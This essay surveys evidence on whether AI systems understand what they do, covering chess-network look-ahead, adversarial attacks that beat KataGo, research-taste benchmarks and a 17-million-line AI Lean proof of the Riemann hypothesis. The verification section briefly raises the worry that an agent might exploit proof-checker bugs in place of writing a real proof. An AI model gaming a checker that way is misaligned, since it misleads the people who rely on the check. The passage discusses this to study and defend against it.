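The square where the player's *second* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the one that had changed and the one where the first move lands, the most sensitive had an effect equivalent to a drop to only about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy before either side had moved.

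*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the look-ahead can reach seven moves, counting each side's moves separately, and that it covers more than one line of play. Some of what looks like chess intuition in this network is therefore a small search it learned to do internally. The finding applies to difficult puzzles with one clear solution, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

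A chess network can find the right move internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move came first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The network's look-ahead worked normally across the collection, but its later layers shifted towards safe moves, and 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

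In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose. Someone who saw only the final move would think the network had missed the solution, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a system has failed to grasp a problem. But the network also fails to use what it has found. Human players often reject a sacrifice they have seen because it seems too risky, but they rarely see a forced checkmate and play something else. With enough tree search, the full program finds the correct moves again, so search makes up for poor judgement here.

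These experiments concern a small network that does nothing but play chess. Sandmann and colleagues leave open whether similar failures affect mathematical reasoning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a network has concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games. Four leading grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated these patterns, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and finally chose moves in new positions.

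All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the start. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Four players are also too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of ordinary practice.

People can learn from a machine that understands nothing. Walter Browne failed in his first attempt to win with a queen against a rook when the computer used a tablebase to defend, but he studied the ending and won on his second attempt. The AlphaZero study is more informative because the researchers extracted patterns from inside the network and showed that they carried over to positions outside the lesson. A tablebase stores only results, so it has no such patterns to extract. The study is fair evidence that AlphaZero organises positions by reusable ideas, some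 of them new to people, but it can't show whether AlphaZero understands why those ideas work.

### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence against understanding comes from Go, where players surround territory and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learns by playing against itself and uses tree search, much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

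The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to defend until it is too late. Human experts have learned the trick and can use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the retrained program and tried two other defences. They trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. They also trained a new program with a transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network, in case that type caused the weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) proposes combining the two types of network as a defence.

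| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | none | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024, after training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

(The researchers trained new adversaries for the later versions. The first two rows include a patch against an earlier trick.)

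Each repair worked against the old adversary but failed against a new one, which usually used another version of the same ring. The transformer program reached professional strength but had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may never have to learn how rings work. More search helped, but even searching ten million positions per move couldn't reliably correct a judgement that was wrong from the start.

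KataGo is still stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone head start. 천 (2026) reports in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that his win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin won the deciding game by quietly building territory, so his victory doesn't seem to have depended on a trick like the ring.

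People have blind spots too. Specialists who worked on Erdős problem 1196 made the same wrong turn for decades, and chess masters misjudged where the rook belongs in the ending that Browne studied. The comparison is unfair to KataGo, because nobody can freeze a grandmaster's brain and play against it millions of times to find its worst mistake. Grandmasters may well have some equally odd ones. People and KataGo differ more clearly in how they correct a weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily explain to a novice how to defend against the ring, whereas KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack after training on a large number of examples. A novice can grasp the general idea that a ring can be surrounded like any other group, but KataGo seems to have learned many particular cases of it. KataGo has an excellent grasp of most of Go and a poor grasp of this part,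 so whether it "understands Go" is probably too broad a question.

### How little experience or search a skill needs

François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. With unlimited training data, or enough hand-written rules, developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

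Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, such as every shape falling to the bottom, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles in one set with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. About 170 times as much computation roughly halved the share it failed to solve. The lower score is more impressive by Chollet's standard because it took much less computation. He regarded o3's method as a search through possible chains of reasoning, guided by the language model. Later versions of the test use harder puzzles and then small games without instructions, and the organisers publish costs alongside scores.

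*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied a similar idea to research. It gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, typically needing less than half the experimental computation to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is likely but its size is uncertain.

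This is evidence against the idea that such models succeed only by trying more things than people do. But the budget covered only experiments, and the model's thinking was limited only by a 120-hour deadline. A model could therefore search through many ideas by reasoning and test only the best. There is some evidence of this. When the researchers made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency appeared to rise by 38%, though the interval includes no gain. The model then often predicted results and decided what would make it abandon an experiment, as a careful researcher does.

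Prediction is a more direct test of understanding, because a researcher who understands a problem should be able to predict some results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that nothing will change and the limit set by random variation.

None of the 540 submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature. This was also true of the human submissions, so it doesn't show a limit on creativity specific to machines. Most of the best work from both groups combined known methods, and the tasks may not have required an invention. A more informative difference was how the two groups judged results. The strongest human experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than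 that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the researchers had not hidden the scoring method from the experts.

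### Choosing the problem

Jaffe and Sherburn's models didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving, and the evidence is less favourable to machines on that task. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

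In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, given only 92 pairs. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

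Both tests use human choices as the standard, which is reasonable for measuring whether a model shares researchers' judgement but can't detect judgement better than theirs. A proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 might be a bad idea or one that the whole field overlooked, as number theorists had overlooked the von Mangoldt function for problem 1196.

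## What do people learn from a proof that no one can follow?

Walter Browne learned a method he could use himself by playing against an endgame table. By contrast, nobody could explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians received in November 2026 from beginning to end. Within a day they had excellent reasons to believe it, but it was much less clear what else they had gained. Philosophers have argued about a milder version of this problem since the 1970s.

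### The debate over the four-colour proof

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem relied on more computer calculation than anyone could check by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting it changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Proofs had always been *surveyable*: a mathematician could read the whole argument and see that each step followed. Mathematicians could not survey the computer's part of this proof, and believed it because they trusted the machine and its program, much as physicists trust their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly by experiment.

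Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose early proofs are brilliant and readable. Later, Simon only announces results, and other Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. He saw no logical difference between this and "by computer", although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Two replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer only extends their means of checking, as pencil and paper do. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs had long included calculations that readers took on trust. Both replies seem right about certainty, since a tested program is less likely than a tired person to make a mistake in a long calculation. But they don't explain why many mathematicians who believed the theorem still disliked the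 proof.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. For Thurston, the aim of mathematics was to improve people's understanding, and proving theorems was only one way to do it.

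Thurston had learned this from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising students to avoid it. The theorems were correct, but outsiders found the papers hard to read, and Thurston seemed to be leaving nothing for anyone else to do. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew.

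### What the checkers of the Riemann proof confirmed

Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the code has about 17 million lines and no comments. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that three days later he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the text as long as he could. It puts the real length at 60,000 pages. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) repeated the larger figure on 4 December, after the correction.

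Nobody has to read the code to check it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The statement covers four points:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording.
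2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement. A proof could cheat by quietly redefining a term, so two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. Each step is valid. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every inference, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

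A computer can accept a proof that rests on a wrong definition. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) recall an early attempt to formalise a famous theorem about primes, in which the definition of "prime" accidentally excluded every number. The computer accepted the proof because anything is true of the members of an empty set. Maier mentions a useful test for such errors in the Riemann case, in which volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formalisation and derived Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

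Unproved assumptions could also go unnoticed in 17 million lines. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports only the three standard ones.

The independent checkers guarded against a bug in Lean itself. AI models found several bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he knew of no agent that had tried this without being asked. He had nevertheless just built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof.

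This is much stronger evidence than a journal's referees normally provide. It doesn't refute Tymoczko, because people still rely on machines that they can't follow step by step, but it leaves little practical reason to doubt the result. The new case is also more extreme than the four-colour proof. People devised the plan of that proof and gave the computer only the cases to check, whereas Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole Riemann argument. In *After the heroes*, an essay on what the proof means for mathematicians, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

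### When the checked proof differs from the written one

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper for people to read and as a Lean proof that a computer can check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they differ, so readers can't assume that Lean checked the paper's argument.

Bastounis and colleagues gave an OpenAI model a faulty written argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked the model to translate it into Lean. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the code, but the written argument was still wrong.

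They describe two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a step that solves an equation for an unknown function and bounds the solution's derivatives. To bound the first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the known function, while the closest Lean theorems use m + 5, so the paper's claim is stronger than what the code proves. The other is in an estimate involving pressure, where the paper and the code give different bounds and prove them by different methods.

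Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. The first mismatch looks minor, since the Lean proof reaches the same conclusion with the weaker estimate. But they warn that the paper's individual arguments still need ordinary refereeing. An AI system that revises Lean code until it compiles can stop at any valid proof, so nothing in the process forces it to keep the original reasoning.

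They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. That result covers every possible text, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to compare one paper with one piece of code. In this case, an OpenAI model described each mismatch in just over three minutes when they asked it about the relevant passage, though they also had to do slow checks by hand.

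DeDeo and Duede describe the problem more generally. Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct if a formal proof corresponds to it. If any formal proof of the same theorem counts as corresponding, it supports the theorem but not the particular argument. For example, a common but faulty version of Euclid's proof claims that N! + 1 is always prime, but 5! + 1 is 121, or 11 × 11. Lean can prove that there are infinitely many primes, but that doesn't make the faulty step correct.

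A formal proof supports a particular argument only if it also follows that argument's steps, which is hard to judge even when people work carefully. The written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture has about 13,000 words and 17 numbered results, while the Lean version has at least 910 definitions and lemmas.

Torres points out that the Riemann proof avoided the problem because it had no written version. The problem returns as soon as somebody writes an explanation, because readers need to know whether it describes the proof that Lean checked, and the checkers don't test this.

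### Must a proof be intelligible?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should expect more of a proof than formal correctness. In the past, proving a theorem nearly always meant grasping the ideas that made it true, which other people could then learn and reuse. A readable proof also gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on someone else's word. A proof that nobody can understand or share provides neither the ideas nor this independent reason for belief, and they propose that intelligibility should be part of the ideal of a proof.

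Mathematicians often fall short of this ideal too. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors, and most people who use the result have checked very little of it. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians rely on one another in practice, but say that what matters is being able to check in principle. But a person could also, in principle, check 17 million lines of Lean one inference at a time. Their argument about ideas is therefore stronger than their argument about checking.

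A proof that people can read may also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that an expert had been reading the draft for months, but that readers using AI models found problems within about eight hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that they want proofs to be both correct and intelligible, but the episode shows that an intelligible proof still needs a formal check.

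Others place great value on simply knowing that a statement is true. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that people who value mathematical truth independently of human understanding "should welcome AI's capacity to generate and confirm mathematical truths". *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), which takes the opposite view, quotes Nguyen and also Levent Doğan, who asks why AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it does not assume this, and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before they accept a result.

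Waiting would delay the use of thousands of published results that, as Maier notes, assume the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is guaranteed to be right if the generalised hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, is true. Alpöge's code covers that family, so the guarantee now holds, and nobody who runs the test has to understand why.

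It therefore makes sense to accept the theorem now without treating the mathematicians' work as finished. Proving the theorem and finishing that work can also earn different rewards. Forshaw reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to pay, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

### Tao's case for digesting proofs

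Terence Tao had already proposed changing what mathematicians reward. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, he argued that proofs used to be scarce and will soon be abundant. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) lists the stages he distinguished:

- generating a proof
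- verifying it
- explaining it
- publishing it
- making it part of the standard theory, which Tao calls *canonicalization*.

AI is already strong at generating proofs and is getting better at verifying them, but the later stages still need people. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for *digesting* proofs, meaning all the work that lets others absorb them. In the last stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and its place among related results. This stage is the slowest because it depends on broad agreement about what matters.

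Tao also gives a practical reason for this work. AI models succeed partly because they learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reorganising. Such reorganising may matter less for systems like AlphaProof, which learn mostly from their own attempts.

Authors can help readers by describing their false starts, but Tao finds current AI tools opaque about how they reach a solution. Anthropic's release of subagent E2's notes is only a partial exception, because it leaves out the model's private reasoning.

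AI proofs may also be hard to read because models choose different routes than people do. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI-generated proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each cites. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to Euclid's, and the AI proofs were more likely to diverge from his on more complex propositions. Readers have to do more work to follow an unfamiliar route, though it isn't necessarily a worse one, as Erdős problem 1196 showed.

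The mathematician Timothy Gowers worries that there will be too few people to do that work. If fewer people spend years becoming experts, he fears, the literature could grow enormously while no human community really understands it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports this concern. Thurston's experience with foliations makes it plausible, since one unusually productive person was enough to drive others away. Gowers's concern also weakens the argument that explanations can always come later, because someone will have to be able to follow them.

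Changing what mathematicians are rewarded for might keep people in the field. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, quoted by McBurnett, compare proofs to gold in a city where visitors arrive with a philosopher's stone, which can make so much gold that it no longer works as money. They expect explanation, teaching and judgement to earn the recognition that proofs once did. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July 2026.) But deciding who deserves credit for a good explanation is harder than deciding who published a proof first, and AI can help to write explanations too.

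### How quickly people have digested AI results

People have sometimes taken decades to understand difficult human proofs. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

Mathematicians have taken up some AI results much faster. Experts turned the poorly written proof of problem 1196 into a clear method that also settled problem 1217. According to The Decoder, one week after OpenAI published its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, human researchers had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The first paper by outside mathematicians about the Navier–Stokes construction appeared on 17 September, twelve days after the agents found it.

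The Riemann proof is a harder test because its readers started with only code. McBurnett lists much of what those readers had produced by the end of November.

| Date | Version | Length | How complete it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | Alpöge's Lean code | 17 million lines | complete |
| 22 November | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages | relies on 13 unproved hypotheses |
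| 25 November | Shorter Lean code, readable edition | 300,000 lines | complete |
| 25 November | Shorter Lean code, compact edition | 76,000 lines | complete |
| by 30 November | Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | takes some steps on trust |

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the shorter code with Claude. Its theorems are identical to Alpöge's, and Rubinstein reports that Lean's checkers accepted the shorter code on 26 November.

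Rubinstein's guide best shows how far readers had got by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes and two simpler estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. But it doesn't prove the inequality, which contains most of the difficulty. Instead, it reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language and relies on the Lean code for the rest. Readers could therefore follow how the inequality leads to the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the inequality holds.

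Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. A complete explanation that experts have checked without relying on the code would be much stronger evidence of understanding than a talk or a draft, but this is a lot of progress for eleven days.

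Claude, Codex and Gemini jointly produced Rubinstein's guide under his direction, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account. This supports Doğan's expectation that AI will help to explain its own proofs. However, McBurnett reports that Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because it explains trivial points at length and interesting ones too briefly.

Reuse is also becoming a less reliable sign that people understand a proof. Within ten days of the announcement, when no complete explanation existed, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. People who adapted the unit distance argument presumably had to understand its main idea, but a company that builds AI provers may be able to extend a method before anyone understands it.

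### Understanding as compression

Zador, who compared the Riemann proof with Deep Blue, argues that people understand a large body of facts when they can replace it with something much shorter from which the facts follow. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin expressed the same idea as "comprehension is compression". The rule for Nim, for example, replaces an endless table of winning positions with a few sentences.

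The view explains why people learned so little from the first version of the Riemann proof. It also makes progress measurable, since the readable edition is about 57 times shorter than the original and the compact edition about 220 times shorter. But the view has a weakness, because people will presumably learn more from the readable edition even though it is four times as long as the compact one. The names, comments and intermediate steps that help readers also take up space.

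Computer searches are an even harder case. A short program that generates the formula, together with a solver of ordinary size, can reproduce the two-petabyte certificate for Schur number five. By length alone, this is a huge compression, but it doesn't explain why the answer is 160 and not 159, because getting from the short description to the answer means repeating years of calculation.

A better version of Zador's idea would therefore count how much work the short description takes to use, as well as its length. The rule for Nim passes, since a person can apply it in seconds, and so does the colouring argument for the mutilated chessboard. The length should also be judged for a reader with a particular education. "Use the von Mangoldt function" is a helpful summary of the solution to problem 1196 for a number theorist but useless to most other people.

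### Truths that may have no short explanation

Some facts may not compress at all. The millionth decimal digit of π is 1, and there is probably no reason for this beyond the calculation. Such cases must be common among arbitrary facts, because there are 2^1000 sequences of a thousand binary digits but fewer than 2^990 binary descriptions shorter than 990 digits. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand can therefore have a description that short.

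Chaitin found an extreme example in mathematics, a number Ω that he defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. Each of its binary digits has a definite value, but axioms that take n digits to write down can settle only about n digits of Ω, plus a fixed number that doesn't depend on the axioms. Proving more digits would require adding axioms that contain roughly as much information as those digits.

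The questions mathematicians find interesting usually have some structure, which makes short explanations more likely than the counting argument suggests but doesn't guarantee them. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the four-colour theorem's list of arrangements to 633, but fifty years after the first proof, every accepted proof still needs a computer. The 7,825 in the Pythagorean triples problem may likewise have no explanation more general than which sums of squares happen to coincide.

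It is very hard to show that no explanation exists. A computer could in principle list every formal proof of under a hundred pages, but there are far too many to check. Even if none of them worked, Gödel's speed-up theorem means that stronger axioms might allow a short proof. Someone who knew only the enormous resolution proofs for large mutilated chessboards might have wrongly concluded that the puzzle had no short proof and stopped looking for one.

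Early signs suggest that a shorter explanation of the Riemann hypothesis proof will be found. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler and, according to McBurnett, regards any real difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. The speed of the first reduction suggests that much of the original length came from how he and Claude had written the proof. But rewriting code is easier than finding a new concept, and even the compact edition is 76,000 lines long. It also relies on Mathlib and draws on theories that take specialists years to learn. Even if the proof could fit in a book, only a few hundred people might be able to follow it, as was true of many famous proofs before AI.
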